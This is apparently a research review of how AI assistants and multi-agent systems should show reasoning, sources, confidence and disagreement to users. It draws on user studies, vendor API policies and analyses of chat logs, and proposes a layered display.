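Participants trusted suggestions that matched solutions they were already considering. One software engineer praised the designer agent's idea for an interactive guide to an app's features, having heard a teammate propose something similar. When a suggestion was new to them, participants wanted to know where it came from and why the agent preferred it to the alternatives. A data scientist liked that one agent had named a real archive of cancer images, because she could look it up outside the conversation.

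Asking for evidence about unfamiliar ideas is sensible, but familiar ideas can be wrong too. Someone who wrongly believes that ibuprofen and naproxen are safe to take together would be reassured if an agent agreed, and might never ask for a source.

The same participants said they wanted the agents to challenge them. One wondered whether the tool would ever call something a bad idea. They valued colleagues who questioned their assumptions but did not readily accept an unfamiliar view from an AI as a useful challenge. A data scientist said part of the reason was that she knew what her colleagues had worked on and could guess what they wanted, but she couldn't see the model's training data or instructions, so she didn't know how to interpret its opinion.

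Adavi and colleagues had instructed the agents to build on one another's contributions in a "yes, and" style, which they acknowledge kept disagreement to a minimum. The complaint therefore applies to these agents and their instructions more than to multi-agent systems in general. The researchers suggest having agents challenge one another, with sources beside any claim the user may not expect. The workers' reactions suggest that the sources would matter at least as much as the disagreement, because without them a challenge would be just another unfamiliar opinion.

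Some participants recognised that the conversation itself could persuade them. One worried that the agents might reinforce "a viewpoint that I haven't got the bandwidth to check". Another noticed that three perspectives could make a solution seem complete even if it overlooked someone it would affect.

Although several agents were on the screen, nearly every participant spent more than half the conversation with just one. A product manager said she felt "stuck with a designer" and had to ask for other views. The system may have judged that agent the most relevant, or participants may have preferred it. Either way, users would have received fewer perspectives than the number of agents listed in the interface suggests.

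The work problems were open-ended, so the interviews can't show whether trusting the agents led to better decisions. The researchers also didn't follow up to see what participants did with the advice. The sessions took place in July and August 2024, and people may react differently to newer models that ask better questions or disagree more readily.

### When the decision is about the user

Job applicants have a different reason for wanting an explanation, since someone else has made a decision about them. *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) describes a prototype in which several agents explain hiring decisions to candidates. In individual interviews, 20 job seekers judged the prototype more trustworthy, fair and actionable than traditional recruitment methods. "Actionable" means that they could act on the information, for example by trying to obtain a missing qualification that had counted against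 them.

The comparison with traditional recruitment does not show that several agents are better than one. A single model that gave clear reasons, or an employer who wrote a detailed letter, might have received equally good ratings. The comparison also doesn't show whether the system deserved its reputation for fairness. An explanation can convince a rejected applicant even if it isn't the real reason for the rejection, and an applicant usually can't compare their treatment with everyone else's.

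The job seekers' approval is still useful evidence about when people may welcome more text. A rejection can affect someone's income for months, and they may apply for similar jobs again. Several minutes of reading is little effort by comparison, especially if it improves the next application.

### Too much text and too little information

People complained of being shown both too much and too little, sometimes in the same study. The table sorts the main problems by task. The last two rows draw on research into tools for people who manage or repair multi-agent systems. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* examines ways for people and models to plan together, and *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps developers diagnose failures.

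| Task | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing an open-ended problem at work | Several agents to keep up with | No sources or reasons for unfamiliar suggestions |
| Directing a system's plan | Plans too complex to manage easily | Only the final output to check |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Raw logs too long and complicated | No clear view of what each agent knew |

The worry in the first row came from a marketing intern, who thought several agents could be more confusing than the single assistant she was used to. Familiarity also mattered in the car experiment, where people wanted less detail for routine requests and more for new or risky ones.

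People who felt overloaded had trouble following the process, while those who wanted more were usually missing a particular fact, such as a source, a reason or a limit. Shortening the text would not solve both problems, but removing most of the agents' discussion and adding one link might. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* describes a trade-off between effort, control and risk for someone directing a plan. Supervising each step is worth the effort only if the user can change something that matters.

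Developers need the detail because the fault may be in any part of the record. Sheng and colleagues therefore organised the record into layers, so that developers could start with a summary and open the parts that looked suspicious. Their tool made developers better and faster at identifying and understanding failures.

The line between developers and end users is becoming less clear as people with varied technical backgrounds build and adjust their own multi-agent workflows (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *XAgen*). The researchers interviewed 12 practitioners and found mismatches between existing debugging tools and what these users need. For example, a marketing manager who has assembled three agents to write a weekly report has to debug them when the report goes wrong, but may be no better prepared than an ordinary user to read the logs.

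## What deployed assistants show and how their users check answers

Developers and end users want different things from a display, and they reach the models in different ways. People who use the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini app see what the vendor has chosen to show. Developers use an API, which lets their own software send questions to a model and receive text back, and they decide how much of that text their customers see. A vendor's API default therefore doesn't determine what users see, either in other companies' products or in the vendor's own app.

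### What developers get by default

Three of the largest vendors no longer send developers the full trace. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that the company's recent Claude models return an empty reasoning field unless the developer requests a summary, which a different model writes. No setting returns the raw text. OpenAI and Google also send summaries only on request. The main exception is DeepSeek, whose API returns the whole trace in a separate field beside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation.

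| Vendor | Date of guide | Sent by default | Sent on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 5 and later) | November 2026 | Answer | Summary, or progress updates (in beta) |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Answer | Summary |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3) | September 2026 | Answer | Summary |
| DeepSeek | August 2026 | Answer and full trace | – |
| xAI (multi-agent) | November 2026 | Leader's answer and tool calls | Other agents' work, encrypted |

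xAI's agents can use their encrypted earlier work (last row) to continue in a later turn. Developers can't read that work, but they still pay for every agent's tokens.

A summary provided on request can also contain very little information. In OpenAI's own example, a developer asks for the capital of France with summaries switched on. The answer has six words and the summary has 74, most of them about keeping the answer short. The summary's only justification for choosing Paris is that the answer is a well-known fact. Questions this simple may produce no reasoning to show, because Claude models can skip it and Google suggests that developers turn it off for looking up facts.

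Anthropic's progress updates are closer to the reports in the car experiment. Between uses of a tool, the model writes the user a note about what it has just found and what it will do next. One example, which begins "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token", contains a finding as well as an action. But Anthropic warns that the models write fewer updates when they work at higher effort or use many tools in a row, and these are the tasks that keep people waiting longest.

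### Products that compare several models

Two products for end users, both called Model Council, show disagreement between models. Castellano, in *What is Model Council?*, describes Perplexity's version, which sends a question to three models, typically from different companies. Another model combines their replies into one answer that shows where they agree and differ. It is available only on the web and only to subscribers to the most expensive plans, which start at $200 a month.

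Microsoft offers its version within Researcher, the Copilot assistant's tool for writing research reports. GPT and Claude models each write a full report on the same question, and a summary lists where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds. Users need a Copilot licence and a place in Microsoft's programme for experimental features.

In both Perplexity's and Microsoft's products, the models answer separately and don't respond to one another, which keeps one model from copying another's mistake. But it also leaves the user to test the points on which they disagree. Perplexity advises users to "move forward with confidence" where the models agree, which is sound only to the extent that the models don't share errors. Perplexity gives the user one answer, while Microsoft gives two complete reports and a comparison. Microsoft's format suits someone preparing a business decision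 better than someone asking about a headache.

### From hidden traces to visible ones and back

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning traces from users. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison quotes the company's reasons, including user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the traces. OpenAI also did not want users to see reasoning that it had not trained to follow its content rules. Willison was "not at all happy" with the decision.

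DeepSeek took the opposite approach with R1 in January 2025, telling developers they could view the trace, show it to their own users, and distil it (train another model on it). A month later, Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning visible, partly so that people could more easily understand and check its answers.

Anthropic and Google later showed less of their models' raw reasoning. With Claude 4, in May 2025, Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense the longest traces, about 5% at first. That month, Google replaced the raw traces in AI Studio, its website for developers, with summaries. Its API had stopped returning raw traces some months before. Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 return a summary unless the developer turns it off, and most later ones return none of their reasoning unless the developer asks.

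### The reasons vendors give

Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting the reasoning text is speed. When an answer arrives word by word, the user otherwise has to wait for the reasoning summary to arrive first. Omitting the summary saves no money, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning trace either way. xAI's reason for omitting reasoning is to keep the response "clean and focused". Google had already warned developers in early 2025, in *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, that the reasoning could be too wordy for end users.

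These are good reasons to keep a display closed at first, but not to refuse to open it when somebody asks. Vendors have justified that refusal by citing misuse and copying. Anthropic's guide mentions "preventing misuse" without explaining what kind. OpenAI is more specific about distillation, and its safeguards include having the API discard saved reasoning when a developer switches to a different family of models and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, when someone edits the earlier part of the conversation. DeepSeek had less to protect, since it let anyone download R1 itself.

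Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on the science experiment with Palod, told the technology site VentureBeat that OpenAI may also have hidden o1's traces because people would have noticed how incoherent they were (*Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, 2025). As an example, he said R1 produced "30 pages of pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. He called his explanation cynical and offered no evidence about OpenAI's motives, but it fits the high frustration ratings that people gave raw R1 traces in the experiment on reading effort.

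### What developers lost

Developers reacted angrily when Google replaced the raw reasoning trace with summaries in May 2025. The opening complaint in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, received 107 likes. Several people had used the raw trace to catch misreadings early. A reasoning model often begins by restating the request, so a developer could see within a paragraph that it had misunderstood, then stop it and rewrite the instructions. One developer wrote that with summaries, they found out only when it was too late.

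Other users had used the trace to see where the model kept returning to an approach that had already failed. One valued its frank criticism of their work, which the polite final answer left out. Another objected that, without the text, customers could no longer check how many tokens Google was charging them for.

People who post on such a forum are heavy users with a grievance, so the thread can't show how common these benefits were. Their evidence is still better than a questionnaire rating in one respect, because a developer who spots a misreading can change the instructions, run the model again and see whether the result improves, which ordinary users can rarely do. A trace also doesn't have to be entirely faithful to be useful to developers. If it starts from the wrong task, that is worth knowing even when the rest doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

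Google staff conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging. In *Massive Regression*, Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager, considered summaries a real improvement in the Gemini app, but he called the developers' case for raw traces clear and said that Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He expected raw traces to become "a critical requirement" as models do more of their work during reasoning. More than a year later, Google's API still offered only summaries, according to its guide.

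People have also made this complaint about agents that work on a person's own computer. McCanna examined the records that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code keeps, and objected that users can log what the agent received, produced and did, but can't recover the reasoning behind its actions from the local files. This would rarely matter to an ordinary user, but someone who has to explain why an agent deleted a file may want that reasoning.

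### When people question an answer

Biswas and Lin used real conversations to examine what users do with what they are shown. They paired each assistant reply with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations. The conversations came from ShareChat, the collection of publicly shared chats, and WildChat, which recorded people's ChatGPT conversations with their consent. A language model sorted the users' messages. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, "my packet says not to" counts as challenging, and carrying on counts as accepting.

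In 368,644 pairs, the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. Users checked or challenged the assistant in 28.7% of these pairs. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" ones and 81% of the "accepting" ones. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

In the saved conversations, assistants often mentioned evidence without linking to it. Words referring to research, experts or reports appeared in 31.9% of the 368,644 replies, and a web address appeared in 1.33%. Correcting for false matches in the word search lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with a web address. But the saved records may lack sources that users could see on screen. Only 0.5% of the replies from Perplexity, a search assistant, contain a web address, so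 much of the gap could come from how people saved the conversations.

Biswas and Lin then asked which features of a reply went with checking and challenging. For each feature they calculated

ratio = [P(check) / P(accept) with the feature] ÷ [P(check) / P(accept) without it],

and the same for challenging, after adjusting for the topic, the length of the reply, the model and the position in the conversation. Suppose users check 10 replies for every 70 they accept. A ratio of 1.10 means that they check 11 for every 70 when the feature is present.

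| Feature of the reply | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Words expressing uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Words expressing confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address (with a coarser adjustment for the model) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Reasoning trace, ShareChat | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Reasoning trace, WildChat | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Expressions of doubt made little difference, far less than the experiment in which a single doubtful sentence lowered acceptance might suggest. Users questioned and objected to replies with links more often than replies without them. Some users may have opened a link and found that it didn't support the claim. It is at least as likely that assistants supply links for disputed matters, which people would question anyway.

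In ShareChat, users challenged replies with a reasoning trace about 5.6 percentage points more often than replies without one, but in WildChat they challenged them about 1.9 points less often. Both differences are too large to be chance, given the size of the collections. The collections differ in their models, users and export formats, any of which could account for the opposite results. A "trace" here means reasoning text that survived in the saved record. The record doesn't show whether the user opened it, so neither result measures the effect of reading the trace.

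Among ShareChat conversations with ChatGPT, users checked or challenged 37.6% of replies from reasoning models and 32.5% of replies from other models. Question difficulty could explain some of this difference, because people choose reasoning models for harder questions, which leave more to dispute. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the broad topic of the opening message, but a topic such as "technical help" includes both easy and hard questions, from a forgotten shortcut to a failing database.

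The wording of a reply was a poor predictor of what the user would do next. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the features of the reply scored 0.551. Predictions from the topic, the kind of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592, and predictions from all of these combined scored only 0.621. In technical conversations, users checked replies slightly more often and challenged them less often when the wording was uncertain. In searches for information, users did both slightly more often when the wording was uncertain.

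Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed at least about 71% of those replies in the most contentious tenth. Many of these contentious conversations involved technical help, and few involved writing tasks. A user who had just challenged one reply was 24.6 percentage points more likely to challenge the next than a user who had just accepted one. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, 18.3 points of that difference remained. Most of the difference therefore comes from some conversations being more contentious throughout, and only a small part from one challenge leading to another. The records can't show whether these conversations were contentious because the user was sceptical, the problem was hard or the model kept getting things wrong.

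These figures are probably least representative of people with one quick question. If a user reads "Yes. You can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together" and takes the tablets without sending a second message, the exchange isn't included in the data. Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the replies were correct, so a rate of 28.7% could mean that users question replies too little or too much.

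### How often anyone opens the reasoning

No company or researcher appears to have published a figure for how often people open a reasoning panel. The closest is Kilpatrick's remark that the percentage of people who "will or do" read the thoughts in the Gemini app is "very small". He gave no number, and "will or do" combines what people had done with what he expected them to do. He was also defending an unpopular decision at the time. Vendors could easily count these clicks, so the lack of a figure has more to do with what they publish than with what they can measure.

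A published figure for the share of users who open the reasoning panel would help, but it would not show why they open it. If 2% did, they might be users who already suspected a mistake, and the panel might serve them well. They might also be enthusiasts who like to watch the model work. A rarely opened panel barely distracts other users, while a trace that opens automatically shows everyone several minutes of text. A low rate is therefore a better argument for closing the panel by default than for removing it.

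### Why defaults are weak evidence

The reasons vendors have given for moving towards shorter displays concern speed, appearance, misuse and competitors. Vendors have not said that people judged answers better without a trace, so the move doesn't show that they tested longer displays and found that they didn't help. Kilpatrick's "better product experience" is a claim about what users like, which was a poor guide to what helped them in the law-school experiment.

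The agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is also weak evidence about what helps users. All three sell access to models that rivals would like to copy, so they have the same motive to withhold traces regardless of how this affects users. DeepSeek's openness may also have a commercial motive, since one developer in the Google thread wrote that R1 had become more valuable to them than Gemini. In early 2025 Anthropic thought raw traces would make answers easier to check, and its later change of default provided no evidence against that claim.

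## Displays for people who want one quick, definite answer

People who ask for one quick, definite answer may want two different things. One is a reply they can read in a few seconds without having to weigh anything up. The other is determinism, meaning that the same question gets the same answer every time. A short display provides only the first. If someone asks a yes-or-no question about two medicines tonight and again tomorrow, the assistant may reply "Yes" and then "No", and either reply looks definite on its own.

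### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model doesn't settle on a single next token. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. If a token has probability *q* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

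*q*^(1/*T*) / (the sum of *q*^(1/*T*) over all tokens).

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 80% and "No" a probability of 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to 94%, and close to zero the software picks it every time. At temperature 1, two people who ask the question get the same answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and neither sees any sign that the other answer was possible. With a reasoning model, the software also samples its reasoning trace, so two runs can diverge early and reach different conclusions.

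Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If the right answer in this example is "No", the assistant will be wrong every time at a temperature near zero, instead of four times in five. Voting has the same weakness. If the software ran the question nine times and showed the majority answer, two people would get the same answer 96% of the time, but that answer would nearly always be wrong.

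Answers can also vary without anything being wrong. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that a model's answers to a security or privacy question can differ from run to run and still be high-quality. The paper raises the concern that conflicting advice confuses people. On an online forum, other members can correct or refine a reply, but someone chatting with an assistant usually sees only one reply.

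### Showing one answer or ten

An assistant could reveal how its answers vary by showing several at once. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization*, tried this with 19 people at a university, nearly all graduate students. Each person considered one question in three conditions: with a single answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers whose similar passages were marked in matching colours. The answers came from GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. After each condition, participants rated their workload, their trust in the AI and how human it seemed.

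None of these ratings differed significantly between the conditions, but with 19 people the study could have detected only a large difference. Swoopes and colleagues doubt that ten answers took no more effort than one, and suggest that participants may not have engaged fully with the longer text. Participants had up to four minutes for the ten unmarked answers, or 24 seconds per answer.

One question was this logic puzzle: Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers printed in the paper name Keira in their first sentence. Two of those eight later contradict this and conclude that it is Clarissa. The paper's example of a single answer also names Keira, so a vote based on the opening sentences would have produced the same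 wrong answer more consistently. Current models should find this puzzle easy, but the same pattern can occur with a harder question.

People who saw the conflicting answers to the puzzle became suspicious. One said that a single answer would have been easier to trust, whereas different answers suggested that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". With other questions, participants took agreement as a sign of accuracy. One said that after getting the same main answer every time, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another thought ten matching answers meant that the model might be drawing on a reliable source, but the answers could equally have come from one shared error, as with agents that agree.

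*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found a larger effect of inconsistency. Participants relied less on inconsistent responses than on consistent ones, and there was no evidence that it mattered whether the responses were correct. People therefore seem to react to inconsistency when they can see it, but a consistent wrong answer lacks that warning sign.

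Few people in a hurry would read ten answers about two painkillers. The software could instead compare the answers and report any important disagreement in one line.

### Leaving the choice to users

Another way to keep a display short is to let users decide whether to open the rest. Sîrbu and colleagues found that explanations on request impose less extraneous load, but a master's thesis, *The Role of Automatic Versus User-Invoked Explanations in Enhancing User Trust* (Sirbu, 2024), weakens that evidence because it found no difference in cognitive effort. The thesis probably reports the same experiment, since it used the same two designs and the same number of people, 96. Effort may have been measured or analysed differently in the two accounts. Sirbu concludes that both designs take little effort, although finding no difference could also mean that both took a lot.

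On-demand displays can also reduce the benefit of a detailed explanation. *Why should I trust you?*, by Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues, reports two experiments on AI recommendations. People felt they understood more when an explanation was detailed, but this benefit was smaller when they controlled whether to see it. The researchers think people probably felt overloaded, though some participants may never have opened the explanation. The ratings don't show whether people actually understood more.

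Progressive disclosure means revealing information in stages. Designers of early word processors used it to hide advanced controls so that beginners made fewer mistakes. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed applying it to explanations after testing a program that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed only an overall rating, while the other also coloured each word according to its contribution to the rating.

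Before using the program, the 74 people in the analysis expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. After trying both, they split evenly, 37 to 37, on which they would rather use again. Thirteen described the colours as distracting, although NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ between the versions. Hiding the workings led some people to overestimate the program. They preferred the plainer version because they thought it considered the whole text and not just individual words, but both versions used the same model, which scored individual words.

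In a follow-up with 12 students, half saw the coloured words only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One of them asked whether pressing it again would show more, and was disappointed that it would not. Springer and Whittaker therefore proposed, but did not test, a button that reveals a sentence of explanation, then the most influential words, then further detail. They also see it as an advantage that a simple first display hides possible errors, because visible errors put people off. Hiding errors may help a company win users, but it is a drawback for anyone trying to decide whether an answer is right.

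*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Hippo, a program that turns a DeepSeek R1 reasoning trace into a tree of topics that users can edit, and pauses for them to answer questions about their circumstances. Sixteen people used it to consider personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. Compared with an editable plain trace, Hippo raised their average sense of control from 4.19 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly raise their satisfaction with the answer.

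The participants differed widely in how much they wanted to be involved. One had long wanted to edit a model's reasoning, while another thought a model that kept asking for confirmation was "not that good". Seven became more cautious about the final answer with Hippo than with the plain trace, and seven became less so, including one who trusted the answer more because it would reflect their own feedback. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the experiment can't show which participants judged better.

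All 16 participants used chatbots every week. Two said they never review a model's reasoning, nine said they rarely do (one to three times in ten), and five said they do so about half the time or more. These are self-reports from people who had agreed to take part in a study of AI reasoning, so the average user may review it even less often. Pang and colleagues suggest shortening the reasoning for routine questions and keeping the full version for decisions with difficult trade-offs.

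### Making people think first

Some designs deliberately slow people down. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them, which they call cognitive forcing functions. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which a simulated AI identified correctly 75% of the time. Depending on the design, they had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to see it. In two simpler designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately.

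When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple designs and 27% with the slower ones, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. The three slower designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, with no significant difference between them, but they did not improve results overall. Since the AI was right three times out of four, the averages imply that people using the slower designs did about five percentage points worse when it was right.

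We can apply the rule for when a display is worthwhile by setting *d* to 0.16 and *f* to 0.05. In the tax example, where one answer in twenty is wrong, a display with a 30-second wait costing 10 pence would bring an average gain of about £2 per question. In the biscuit example, it would bring an average loss of about 11 pence. This assumes that people react to tax advice as they did to pictures of meals, which nobody has tested.

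People also tended to dislike what helped them. When the AI was wrong, those who trusted and liked the system least tended to do best. It would therefore be hard to get users to accept a mandatory wait, particularly those who came for a quick answer.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and split participants into a high and a low half. They conclude that the slower designs mainly benefited people who enjoy thinking, though the evidence is mixed.

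| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, simple designs | 8% | 9% |
| Found the right ingredient, slower designs | 29% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement, simple designs | 2% | 3% |
| Also chose the best replacement, slower designs | 11% | 6% |

Both groups became much better at finding the ingredient, by similar amounts. Only the group that enjoys thinking improved significantly on the full task. This group also trusted and liked the slower designs less than the simple ones, while the other group's ratings did not change significantly. So people who don't enjoy effortful thinking may tolerate an occasional demand for it.

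People who enjoy thinking may also want a quick answer at times. A pharmacist who does logic puzzles at weekends may still want a dose confirmed in five seconds during a busy shift. An assistant that adjusted its display to personality alone would show this pharmacist too much deliberation.

### A layered design

These findings suggest a display with four layers. The answer comes first, followed by one line about confidence or disagreement if there is something worth reporting. A short summary opens on request, and from there the user can open the full record, including any trace, agents' discussion and sources that the vendor makes available. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) proposes a similar four-level structure for long conversations, from an overview down to the original text. Nobody appears to have tested either arrangement as a whole against showing the answer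 alone.

Putting the answer first lets users get it quickly, and in the law-school experiment an added summary did not raise scores. But users lose the benefit of thinking before they see the answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested an on-demand design that hid the AI's suggestion, whereas an answer-first display hides only the explanation. Even an answer without an explanation can be very persuasive. In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people abandoned their own correct answer in 94 of 203 cases.

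The same experiment gives some support for including a line about confidence. Among the 18 people who saw the AI's confidence level, accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.004). Confidence levels were also among the two lightest of the six kinds of support tested, as measured by how much information people had to process. Questions meant to make people reflect were the heaviest and brought no significant gain. The groups were small, and the paper is inconsistent about some of the other displays. For example, text explanations improved performance according to its abstract but not according to its detailed results. Its tests also measured changes within each group, so they don't establish that confidence levels worked better than reflective questions.

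A confidence line can do harm if it doesn't track accuracy. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, one sentence changed how many answers people accepted, even though the answers were the same. It is safer for the line to report that the model's runs disagree than that they agree. If two runs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but ten matching runs are weaker evidence than they seem, even that the model answers consistently. A model that gave a different answer a quarter of the time would still produce ten matching runs about 6% of the time.

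A useful rule from Conklin and North is that the summary should keep unresolved disagreements and not replace several conflicting claims with one fluent sentence. In the painkiller example, the summary would mention the objection about cold remedies.

The full record is mainly for people who must investigate or defend an answer. More detail may make other users sceptical without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a display that linked the claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. They trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

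| Layer | Evidence for it | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | A summary did not raise scores in the law-school experiment | That the time saved is worth the loss of independent thought |
| One line on confidence or disagreement | Chen, Luo and Sra on confidence levels; people relied less on inconsistent responses | Reporting only disagreement, and how much disagreement is enough |
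| Summary on request | Sîrbu and colleagues on lower load, though the thesis found no difference | What the summary must include |
| Full record behind the summary | Developers used traces to catch misreadings | That ordinary users benefit from having it available |

### Two painkillers and a unit conversion

The rule for when a display is worth showing can be used to decide which layers should appear without a click. In the painkiller example, suppose the answer "Yes" is wrong for one person in 100, perhaps because they have already taken a cold remedy that contains ibuprofen. Most of these people would come to no harm and a few would need treatment, so the average loss from accepting a wrong answer might be £200. Rejecting a right answer means a ten-minute call to a pharmacist, worth £2. All these numbers are invented, as are the values of *d* in the table. Each display makes people reject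 an extra 5% of right answers, and time is again valued at £12 an hour.

| Display | *d* | Reading cost | Net if 1 answer in 100 is wrong | Net if 1 in 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some cold remedies already contain ibuprofen, so check the packet first." | 0.30 | 1p | +49p | +£5.90 |
| Summary | 0.05 | 4p | −4p | +87p |
| Full trace | 0.10 | 50p | −40p | +£1.41 |

The warning line does best because it takes three seconds to read and shows people what to check. The summary and the trace aren't worth reading routinely, but both become worthwhile if there are signs that the answer is much less reliable than usual. A line reporting disagreement could be such a sign. Without one, a user has no good way to know which column of the table applies.

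A unit conversion justifies only a very short display. Suppose someone asks how many kilometres there are in 26.2 miles, the assistant is wrong one time in 1,000, and a mistake costs £5. Even a perfect display, which exposed every error and raised no false alarms, would save only half a penny per question. That is worth about a second and a half of the user's time, enough to read about six words. "26.2 × 1.609 = 42.2 km" is about that long. The assistant can also pass the calculation to a calculator, which returns the same result every time, so in this case the answer can be both quick and deterministic.

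Some conversions need a short note because the question has two right answers. Ten gallons is 37.9 litres in American gallons and 45.5 litres in imperial ones. A model that samples its words might use American gallons in one conversation and imperial gallons in the next. Making it always use American gallons would still mislead users who meant imperial ones, unless it added "45.5 litres if you mean imperial gallons" to its answer.

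### When a warning should interrupt

A serious weakness of layered displays is that people who want a quick answer are probably the least likely to open the layer that contains a warning. Most of the 16 people in the Hippo study rarely or never reviewed a model's reasoning. Earlier research that Buçinca and colleagues cite found that people with a low need for cognition rely more on surface cues, such as how authoritative a source seems. A short, confident answer may lead them to stop looking. A company could then claim that it had warned them because the warning was available in a panel, even if they never opened it.

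Serious disagreement should arguably never be hidden behind a click. The University of Passau's *Uncertainty-Triggered Intelligent Explanations in LLM-based Data Assistants*, an advertisement for a student thesis project, describes explanations that appear only when the system detects that its output is likely to be unreliable, for instance because several responses conflict. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest slowing people down only in the small share of cases where this is likely to improve the decision. Both are proposals, and neither includes a test of whether people in a hurry would heed the interruption.

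A display that interrupts too often would not suit people who want a quick answer. An early version of Hippo stopped at every step for confirmation. This demanded too much attention, so Pang and colleagues limited the pauses to points where the user's input seemed useful. People were still frustrated when similar questions came up in different branches, so the researchers added a filter for duplicates.

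The earlier example of three copies that share most of their errors shows how difficult the balance is. Suppose the assistant displays one copy's answer and interrupts the user whenever the three disagree. Over 1,000 questions, it would interrupt 141 times, and the displayed answer would be wrong in about 50 of those cases and right in the other 91. Another 150 wrong answers would appear without warning because all three copies had made the same mistake.

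Designers can reduce the false alarms by considering what depends on the disagreement. Conklin and North suggest ranking the steps in a trace by multiplying a measure of uncertainty by a measure of the consequences, so that people inspect the most important doubts first. They call this a design hypothesis, and they would keep critical contradictions visible whatever the score. By the same logic, a display should not interrupt anyone when two runs differ over whether biscuits need 12 minutes or 13, but it should when they differ over whether ibuprofen and naproxen are safe together. In that case the warning should replace the "Yes", because someone who reads that word first may take the tablets before reading the warning.

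A question can sometimes serve the same purpose with less delay. "Have you taken a cold remedy today?" takes about two seconds to read, and the person with the headache knows the answer. Catching the 150 shared errors requires a check from outside the model. The assistant could compare its answer with the NHS page before displaying it and, if the two conflict, tell the user so before giving the answer.
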